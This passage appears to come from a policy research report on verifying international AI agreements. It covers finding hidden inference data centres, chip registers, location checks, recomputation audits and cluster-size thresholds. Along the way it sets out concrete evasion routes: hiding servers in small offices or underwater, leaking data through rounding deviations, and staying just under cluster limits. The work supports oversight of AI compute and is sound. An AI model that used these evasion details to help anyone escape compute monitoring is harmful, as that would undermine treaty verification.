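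Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. But the owners of the sites in the database were mostly not hiding them. The researchers usually started from a news story, a company announcement or an existing database, then used images to work out the details. They acknowledge that they may miss sites under 100 megawatts (MW), which could together provide a significant amount of computing. FAS also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear visual signature.

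Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a site's cooling equipment changes with its size. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and usually has tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioner that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

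They put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, mainly because of a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of these. Better images or software might lower the limit. But some large sites lack the main clue, which is obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard data centres have none, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

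Thermal images can show whether a site is running. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the satellite company SatVu advertises 3.5-metre resolution and says it can detect when a data centre starts operating. A Space.com article, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, describes a SatVu image in which warm chillers and transformers indicate which parts of the mining centre are active.

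Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from computing is difficult to mask. Heat from a small site is much easier to mask. Full sun delivers about one kilowatt per square metre, so a 22 kW site gives off as much heat as sunlight delivers to 22 square metres of roof, an area smaller than two of SatVu's pixels. The contrast would be greater at night, but an analyst would still have to tell a server room from a supermarket's refrigeration. Owners of larger sites can mask their heat by building underground or releasing it into a large body of water.

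### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas a busy data centre has a nearly constant load. Inspectors with access to utility records could look for that pattern, but many other customers also run around the clock. At 10 MW they include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and at 1 MW they include hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of the load does not identify an AI site at either scale. Load size is more useful when combined with images, since an ordinary-looking site may use a surprising amount of power. An owner can avoid utility records altogether by generating electricity on site.

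Detection by power or heat also becomes less effective as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. The 10 MW limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, but after three years at that rate, some 40,000 H100e of newer chips could go unnoticed at the same power.

### Purchases, people and inspections

Large data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' public statements and private records could expose a hidden site. Customs officers could look for chip imports that exceed the needs of the declared sites. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

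These records are most useful for finding big projects. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre typically costs about $30 billion. Sixteen H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $480,000, which many businesses could spend without attracting attention, and the two servers holding them need no new building or substation. A buyer could also order through a shell company or use older chips already in the country.

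A large project also involves many people who might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could offer rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. But one or two people can look after sixteen chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal such small deployments.

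An organisation with many small sites runs a greater risk. Suppose it hides 10,000 H100s in 625 offices, with sixteen in each, and every office has a 1 per cent chance per year that somebody reports it. If those chances are independent:

chance of no report in a year = 0.99^625 ≈ 0.2 per cent

Investigators could use one report to trace the other offices through shared suppliers, payments and staff. If 625 unconnected businesses owned the servers instead, inspectors could expect about six reports a year, but each would reveal only one site.

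Inspectors can establish whether a building contains any AI chips, but they need a reason to choose that building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 100 kW. Inspectors who visited every one would still miss servers in ordinary offices.

Surprise inspections also matter more at small sites, because two servers can be driven away in a van and a gigawatt campus can't. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a proposed American law against chip smuggling because it provides for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Owners could therefore remove incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived.

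### Why inference leaves fewer clues than training

Much of the research on hidden data centres concerns training sites, which need a very large power connection or unusually fast links to other sites. Inference replicas need neither, so an operator can put them in existing buildings with ordinary power and internet connections.

Their internet traffic is also unremarkable. The sixteen H100s modelled earlier produce about 11,200 tokens per second while handling 500 requests at once. At four bytes per token, and with eight input tokens for every output token, the text going in and out amounts to about 3 megabits per second, similar to a high-definition video stream. Electricity use may look normal too, because a server that office staff use is busy during working hours and mostly idle at night, like the rest of the office.

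Inference also needs less maintenance than training, which makes remote or sealed sites more practical. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could hide a training cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They found that thermal images would be unlikely to reveal it outside shallow, calm water. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can install the power cables it would need.

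Repairs would be the owner's worst problem. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, and technicians cannot reach a loose connector inside a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

This obstacle would be much smaller for inference, because a broken server stops only its own replica of the model. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney for two years, shifting work away from the few that failed. The capsule contained no AI chips, so it is only indirect evidence, but the same approach could work in a locked basement that nobody visits for months.

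### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips, with data-centre monitoring as a supplement. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and that an operator could combine many such clusters. Searching for data centres would also turn up many irrelevant ones, since more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to computing other than AI when they wrote. But chips come from a narrow supply chain, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants for inspectors to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

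Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could track chips from the factory to their destruction. Owners would declare where each chip was and who owned it, and inspectors would check a random sample, perhaps using cameras and hard-to-forge serial numbers. They treat satellite images, searches for undeclared sites, supplier information and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined state could evade these methods.

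Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking does not break down at any particular facility size, since the register covers every chip individually. Sampling complicates this. Suppose a register lists one million chips, of which 10,000 are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips at random:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

If only sixteen chips are missing, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 to have the same chance of detecting the loss. Random checks therefore reveal large losses well but often miss small ones. But if thousands of owners each divert sixteen chips, the total loss is large, and inspectors will probably discover some of it.

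### What a chip register would leave out

The largest gap is probably chips sold before tracking began. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 60,000 sites with sixteen H100s each. The total stock has roughly doubled since then, so the untraced number may also be larger.

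Owners could declare their existing chips when an agreement began, and Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify many of those declarations retroactively. Chips that smugglers had already moved would be harder to recover, because their holders would have little reason to come forward. If someone smuggled chips after registration, the last registered owner could not produce them, so inspectors would at least know they were missing.

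The records could also become inaccurate if an owner sold a server without reporting the sale, or declared it scrapped and kept using it. To prevent this, inspectors would need to track used chips from buyer to buyer and confirm that owners had destroyed the ones they declared scrapped.

A register of AI chips would also omit gaming cards and ordinary processors. MIRI says most of these are not powerful enough to require monitoring for now, but its judgement mainly concerns training. A gaming card can already run inference on a model that would have been at the frontier one or two years earlier. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to pool large numbers of consumer chips. Whistleblowers and agencies would be much less likely to notice individuals using their own chips.

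### Remote location checks

Chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

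If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the chip must be within 1,000 km of that server. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area, though usually not to a single building.

This method works as well for one chip as for 100,000, provided that nobody can copy the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could give false locations, and that chips would probably need better protection against tampering. A chip without an outside connection cannot reply, but inspectors could treat a missing reply as a reason to visit the chip's last registered address.

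In November 2026 the US Congress was still considering whether to require location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements untested and "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that it could implement them.

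The bill would not necessarily lead to remote checks. According to Rehman, they are one of about four options in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, and the Commerce Department could choose on-site audits instead. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. The bill also covers only exported chips, so it would leave out most of the world's AI computing power, about 72 per cent of which is in the United States.

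### How small a site each method could find

No published study tests all these methods against hidden inference sites, so the limits below are approximate. Those for thermal images, purchase records and whistleblowers are rough guesses based on the examples above.

| Method | Smallest site it could probably find |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s |
| Thermal images | Perhaps 1 to 10 MW |
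| Electricity records | 1 to 10 MW, in combination with other evidence |
| Supplier, customs and bank records | Perhaps 1,000 H100s, a purchase of about $30 million |
| Whistleblowers | Perhaps a site that a dozen people know about |
| Inspections | Any size, if inspectors have the address |
| Chip register | Any size in principle, but random checks rarely reveal small losses |
| Remote location checks | A single chip, if it is online and its key is secure |

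These limits assume the owner is not trying hard to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e might escape detection if their owners actively conceal them, although intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

The last two methods depend least on a site's size, but they work only for chips that inspectors already know about. Sixteen H100s bought before registration began would probably stay hidden unless someone who knew about them reported them.

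## Checking how much inference a declared provider runs

The easiest case for a verifier is a data centre that its operator has declared and agreed to open to inspectors, because nobody has to search for the site. The inspectors still need to find out how much inference the chips have run. The operator's software records that figure, but inspectors from a rival state would have little reason to trust it.

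### What an inspector could measure

The simplest measure is chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were busy. But how much inference a chip-hour produces can vary widely with the batch size. In Epoch AI's example, a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 completes almost 60 times as many requests per chip-hour with a batch of 870 as with a batch of 10.

A count of operations would capture that difference, but inspectors have no independent way to get one. The operator controls the software that reads a chip's counters. Power readings are harder to fake, but chips use electricity to move data as well as to calculate, so power gives only a rough estimate of the count.

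The operator's software counts tokens too, and it could omit some, especially tokens that stay inside the building, such as messages between agents. Even a complete count would not show how much computing the tokens took.

If an agreement treats training and inference differently, inspectors also have to tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart think power and network sensors might distinguish the two, but that a state could disguise one as the other if it accepted some loss of speed. They suggest that an inspector review the operator's code once while recording the chips' power draw, then compare later readings with that baseline.

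No single measure is enough, so most proposals combine several. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors, cameras, sensors, declarations and repeat runs at the same site. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

### Recomputing a sample of the records

A verifier can check an operator's records by running some of the work again. The operator records each request, including the model, the input and the output. It then computes a hash of the record, a short string that changes if the record changes and that nobody can practically reverse. The verifier receives only the hashes, so the operator can't alter its records later without getting caught.

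The verifier then picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator loads the full record into a secure cluster that both sides have checked. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hash, runs the stated model on the stated input, and compares the new output with the recorded one.

As with random checks of a chip register, the number of checks needed depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This holds for an operator of any size, so the verifier needs to check only a tiny share of a large operator's records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent is 17 million. An error of that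 size hardly matters to a cap on total computing, but it could hide a great many forbidden uses.

### Fingerprinting all traffic

Recomputation can't reveal a request that the operator never recorded. To close this gap, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, since secret work is of little use to an operator who cannot get the results out.

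In their design, all traffic between the chips and the outside world passes through a gateway device. Each packet of data has a header with routing information, and an operator could hide messages in some of the header's fields. The device overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible. It also sends the verifier hashes of the packets' contents. When the verifier later picks a hash, the operator has to produce the original traffic in a secure facility and show that a declared job generates exactly that data.

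Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Splitters in the optical fibre give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. When the device needs a random number to overwrite a field, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. They assume the least efficient format, in which every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper. The traffic is then 40 GB per second, or about 1,260 million GB a year. Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient formats could cut the amount of data by several orders of magnitude.

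Nobody has built the device yet. The paper mentions a software simulation that handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/8,000 of the estimated traffic. Other researchers have built header-cleaning equipment that runs at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than security. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

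The method works only if all data leaving the data centre passes through the gateway, so inspectors would also have to guard against radio signals and other hidden channels. It is weakest against work with a short result, because a group of agents could spend weeks on a problem inside the data centre and send out an answer of a few sentences. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say the verifier would need a separate check on how heavily the operator uses its chips.

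### Why a second run can give a different answer

Both methods depend on getting the same output twice, which is hard because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition affects the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn. If it added the fours first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010.

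AI chips divide long sums among many small processors, and the order in which the numbers are added can depend on the chip, the software and the batch size. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the reply may be different too.

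Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, most of which have simple remedies. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the operator has to record the random seed. In some mixture-of-experts models, the choice of expert depends on the other requests in the batch, so the verifier has to rerun the whole batch. Hardware errors are rare, and a second rerun would normally expose them.

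If the verifier tolerates small deviations to allow for rounding, an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues, using results from Rinberg and colleagues, estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could transmit 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

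The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya argues that the operator needs to record only the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding this way for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that gives the same output whatever the batch size.

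A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that one inconsistent component in the system would prevent a match, and that operators would have to recheck everything after each software update. Cankaya replied that most popular inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and the commenter then conceded the point for inference but not for training.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

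Compute accounting is a way to look for work that left no record. The verifier starts with the total time available on the declared chips, subtracts the time used by confirmed work, and examines the remainder. A thousand chips have 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If confirmed jobs used 680,000 of them, the remaining 40,000 are equivalent to about 56 chips working all month.

Unaccounted-for capacity does not prove cheating, because demand falls at night and equipment breaks. The operator therefore has to show that the chips it reports as idle were idle. It could switch them off under observation, or the verifier could fill their memory with random data and request randomly chosen pieces at short notice. If the answers come back quickly enough, the data must still be in memory, which leaves no room for a model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take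 tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours.

An operator could also hide spare capacity by claiming to have run confirmed jobs less efficiently than it did. Baker and colleagues would use sensors to look for jobs that run unnecessarily slowly or draw more power than they should. The rounding differences that complicate recomputation depend on the batch size, so an exact rerun can help show whether the operator processed 10 requests at a time or 870.

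Sensors have a margin of error, and Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go undetected within it. If the margin were 5 per cent, an operator with 100,000 chips could conceal the work of 5,000.

### Secure hardware on every chip

Chips could also keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues describe chips that run only approved system software and sign a certificate identifying the model, input and output of each job. These certificates would be the most direct evidence available, since the verifier would not have to infer anything from power or traffic.

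The certificates would be reliable only if the chip's owner, possibly with a government's help, could not tamper with the chip. Individual researchers with small budgets have already broken security features from leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

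Rival states would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Cankaya recommends against relying on this, partly because nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

A compromise would be to put a secure processor beside each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since early 2024 on security features built into the chips, and expected development to take another two to five years.

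### Protecting users and trade secrets

Inference records can include medical details, classified documents and unreleased software, and a rerun also needs the model's weights. Hashes protect most of this, but they don't protect very short pieces of text. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could hash each one in advance and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest grouping at least ten tokens under each hash.

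For the reruns, Cankaya proposes a sealed room inside the operator's data centre with three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All three would process the same records, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs matched. The result would normally contain only the hashes the verifier had asked about.

Storing records is also a problem, because some AI companies promise customers not to keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or storing a random sample that the verifier selects by hash. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of inference, so the difficulty is legal and commercial.

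To enforce a ban on certain uses, somebody would also have to judge what each sampled request was for. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors do this inside the sealed room. Commenters replied that such inspectors would raise many false alarms, among which a cheating operator could hide real violations.

### Holding the weights at a few sites

Scher and Thiergart also consider how to monitor a particular model wherever it runs. They judge it difficult to verify anything about all of a model's inference, because the verifier has to know about every running copy and confirm that each has the required oversight. They find it most promising to keep the weights at a few monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from removing a copy.

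This arrangement could work for closed models, whose developers already have good reason to guard the weights. But ordinary security protects a company from thieves, and here the company itself or its government might try to move the model. The arrangement would also restrict business, because every cloud data centre serving the model for the developer would need the same protection.

This approach does not work for published weights, because nobody has a list of the downloaded copies and better security at the developer's site does not affect them. Scher and Thiergart also mention encrypting weights so that only approved chips can read them, and running one essential layer of a model at a monitored centre. Neither would help if a complete, unencrypted copy were already in circulation. Restricting nearly all AI chips to approved models could cover published weights too, but the researchers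 consider this probably infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware.

For models with published weights, a verifier has to monitor chips instead of copies of the model. At a declared site, published weights make recomputation easier, because the verifier can rerun the model without access to a trade secret. Only the users' data and the operator's own software need protection.

In later work from MIRI, Scher and colleagues are no more confident. They write in their notes on the treaty's article about chip use that it is "unclear how difficult it would be to monitor AI inference activities". Many AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, they point out, but they don't know whether this monitoring is comprehensive or would remain reliable as models improved. They considered the problem easier in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously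 seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that reason is less reassuring now.

### Neoclouds and 100-chip clusters

The proposals for monitoring chip use mainly target large operators. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of chips, and Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for about 100,000 chips or more. The table applies some of the figures above to smaller operators, at $30,000 per chip.

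| | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips | $3 million | $300 million | $6 billion |
| 1 per cent of that value | $30,000 | $3 million | $60 million |
| Chips that a 1 per cent error could hide | 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of chips needed for 3,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day | 28% | 0.28% | 0.014% |

Recomputation itself takes little compute at any of these sizes. At the rate in Cankaya's example, 100 chips would handle 8.5 million requests a day, so 3,000 reruns would add less than 0.04 per cent to their work, or a few per cent if each rerun had to include a batch of 64.

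The last row concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya treats as a possible replacement for the sealed room. This cryptographic method lets an operator prove that a model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. In one test, a chip took 803 seconds to produce a single proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, daily audits would take up more than a quarter of a 100-chip cluster's time, and monthly audits about 1 per cent.

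Checks at a small site can also be less precise, because a given percentage error hides fewer chips. A verifier that cared only about the total could draw a single sample across many sites. For a thousand clusters of 100 chips each, a sample of 3,000 checks would average about three per cluster.

Equipment and staff are harder to share. Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10 per cent of the value of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100 chips, those limits are about $300,000 and $30,000. A simple traffic tap might fit this budget, since a suitable programmable chip costs about $4,000. The sealed room would exceed it, because it might need three racks of servers, and the chips in just one eight-H100 server cost about $240,000.

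Staffing one guard post around the clock takes at least four full-time employees. Scher and colleagues mention that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. If a million H100e were spread over 100-chip clusters, two inspectors per site would mean 20,000 inspectors at 10,000 sites. By comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Small operators could send their records to a shared room instead, but confidential data would then have to leave their premises.

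A neocloud with 10,000 chips could probably afford the equipment, but it might not have the information needed for a rerun. Many of its customers rent bare chips, install their own models and encrypt their own traffic. The neocloud can report chip-hours and power readings, but the customers hold the prompts, weights and software settings. An agreement would therefore have to require the customers to keep records too.

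Secure hardware would suit small clusters best, because its cost per chip would be about the same for a cluster of any size, but it is the furthest from being ready. Scher and colleagues instead propose moving small clusters into larger buildings. Their treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility, and inspectors could demand further consolidation if there were too many sites to monitor. Owners would use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Businesses that bought servers to keep data on their premises would lose that benefit, so they would have a reason to resist the move or not declare their chips.

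## Size thresholds and exemptions for small clusters and consumer devices

Monitoring every small cluster would be too expensive for inspectors, so an agreement would probably include a de minimis threshold, a size below which owners need not declare their hardware or its use. The exemption would spare owners of small clusters the cost of inspections. However, anyone who wanted to avoid inspection would also know how small to keep their clusters.

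### What a threshold can measure

Negotiators could set the threshold by the speed of a single chip, the size of a cluster, an operator's total hardware, the amount of use or the type of device. Each choice would wrongly cover or exempt some owners.

| Threshold based on | Exempts by mistake | Catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A huge cluster of slower chips | A researcher with one fast chip |
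| Cluster | One operator's many small sites | Unrelated servers that share a building |
| Operator | A company that splits its chips among subsidiaries | A small cloud company whose many customers each use little |
| Total use | A powerful cluster whose owner under-reports its work | Harmless bulk work, such as choosing advertisements |
| Device class | Consumer machines that can do a server's work | Old, weak chips built for data centres |

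A chip threshold is the easiest to check, because a laboratory can test a sample. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, uses one for sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider a license application case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second and a processing score below 21,000, and the seller meets other conditions. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824.

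Limits of this kind do not restrict how many chips a buyer can collect, so BIS also capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of those to American customers. An inference agreement would need a similar limit on quantity. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so an agreement that exempted all chips slower than half an H100 would exempt a data centre with 100,000 A100s, which together equal about 32,000 H100s.

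If the threshold were based on total use, inspectors would have to measure an owner's use to find out whether the owner was exempt, which is the work the exemption was supposed to save them.

### The covered chip cluster

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a cluster threshold. Its term for a cluster that must be in a declared facility is "covered chip cluster". Originally the term meant any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any one of these tests:

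- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers have a combined speed of more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They work together over a network.

Three servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them. Two such servers are not covered, because 16 H100s equal the limit but don't exceed it. The location test stops an owner from dividing a room full of chips into separate groups on paper. It could also cover three small companies that rent offices in the same tower and have one of these servers each.

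If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the treaty, with notes explaining why the limit is 16. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to monitor training, in about a week, but would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. The training times don't justify the limit for inference, which involves no such wait. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because sites become difficult to find below about 100 chips, but the notes say the limit might still have to fall to eight. MIRI concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

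### Why the limit now includes memory

In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, which covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that under the old definition, a developer could train a model on many clusters just below the limit, connected over ordinary internet links far slower than 25 gigabits per second. The treaty already prohibited this, because the clusters would be working together. But an inspector who found one of them might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

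Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far such a developer could get. In the simulation, each site has at most 16 H100e and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and training can last up to two years. The cheapest arrangements under the old definition were:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips at each site | Memory at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
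|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

In the simplest form of distributed training, each site holds a complete copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can train a much larger model. According to Rahman, the new limit reduces the largest model that fits at one site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer must then either train a model too small for the available computing power or split a larger one between sites and lose efficiency.

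Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. MIRI also gives the fivefold figure but says the cost of a frontier-scale model "nearly doubles". The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because they mean more people who might report the operation.

The amendment would still exempt the table's arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, because they use 16 H100s per site, which is exactly the memory limit. The simulation is uncertain at large scale because the largest published run using this family of methods trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the experiments behind Rahman's efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model.

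### Serving a model below both limits

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters at half a byte each, so it fits on eight H200s. These GPUs count as 8 H100e and have 1,130 GB of memory, so they are below both limits. Sixteen H100s are also below both limits, and at full load they could generate nearly a billion output tokens a day at the rate estimated earlier.

Newer chips reach the limits in smaller numbers. By Rahman's figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack counts as about 2.3 H100e and has 192 GB of memory. Seven of them would stay within the speed limit but exceed the memory limit, so an exempt cluster could have at most six. A standard server with eight B200s, which are closely related chips, would exceed both limits. A business that replaced its eight-H200 server with the next generation's equivalent would therefore have to house the new server in a declared facility.

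The memory limit also restricts inference, although MIRI added it to restrict training. At half a byte per parameter, 1,280 GB can hold at most 2.56 trillion parameters, and that would leave no room for users' caches. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it does not fit. Under the old definition, an exempt cluster of 50 A100s could have held it easily. An operator could still get around the new limit by compressing K3 further, to about 1,050 GB at 3 bits per parameter, or by keeping some of its experts in a computer's ordinary memory. Either method would somewhat reduce quality or speed.

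The tests for a networked cluster are a bigger weakness. The treaty's link-speed limit is about 8,000 times the 3 megabits per second that 16 busy H100s need to serve users, and independent replicas need no links to each other. Some researchers see inference's low bandwidth needs as useful, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments that support using slow links to limit a data centre to inference. A test based on link speed cannot detect an operator who serves one model from a hundred offices.

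The remaining test is whether the chips work together. Suppose a company has 100 exempt clusters and a website that sends each visitor to whichever cluster is available. A strict inspector could call this one workload, since the clusters share customers and a web address. The company could reply that each cluster answers its own requests and never communicates with the others. In distributed training, sites have to send each other updates, which an inspector might trace. In parallel serving, an inspector would have to look for evidence in the company's accounts and in the software that directs visitors.

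An agreement could apply its threshold to the total number of chips an operator controls, wherever they are. A company with 100 clusters of 16 H100s would then have 1,600 chips and would clearly be covered. The rule would not cover 100 unrelated businesses that each owned one such cluster, so the total amount of exempt computing could still be large.

### Gaming cards and consumer devices

A device-class exemption would let inspectors ignore gaming cards, laptops and phones. American export controls have included a partial version since October 2023. Under BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, exporters can send some controlled chips to China without an ordinary licence after notifying the agency. The exception excludes chips that meet the top performance criteria if they are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter", but a gaming card with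 the same measured performance can qualify.

Classification therefore depends partly on the product's intended market. In *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, BIS asks exporters for a data sheet or similar document showing whether the chip is for data centres or consumers. A manufacturer has some control over that evidence because it could sell nearly the same chip as a gaming card and as a server part. Buyers could then put the gaming cards in servers.

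BIS has tightened the rules around the exception. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, factories that make or package certain advanced chips for other companies must now presume the chips are for data centres, unless an approved designer or packaging company attests otherwise or the chips meet other conditions. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the strictest licensing rules apply to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, but still allows certain exceptions.

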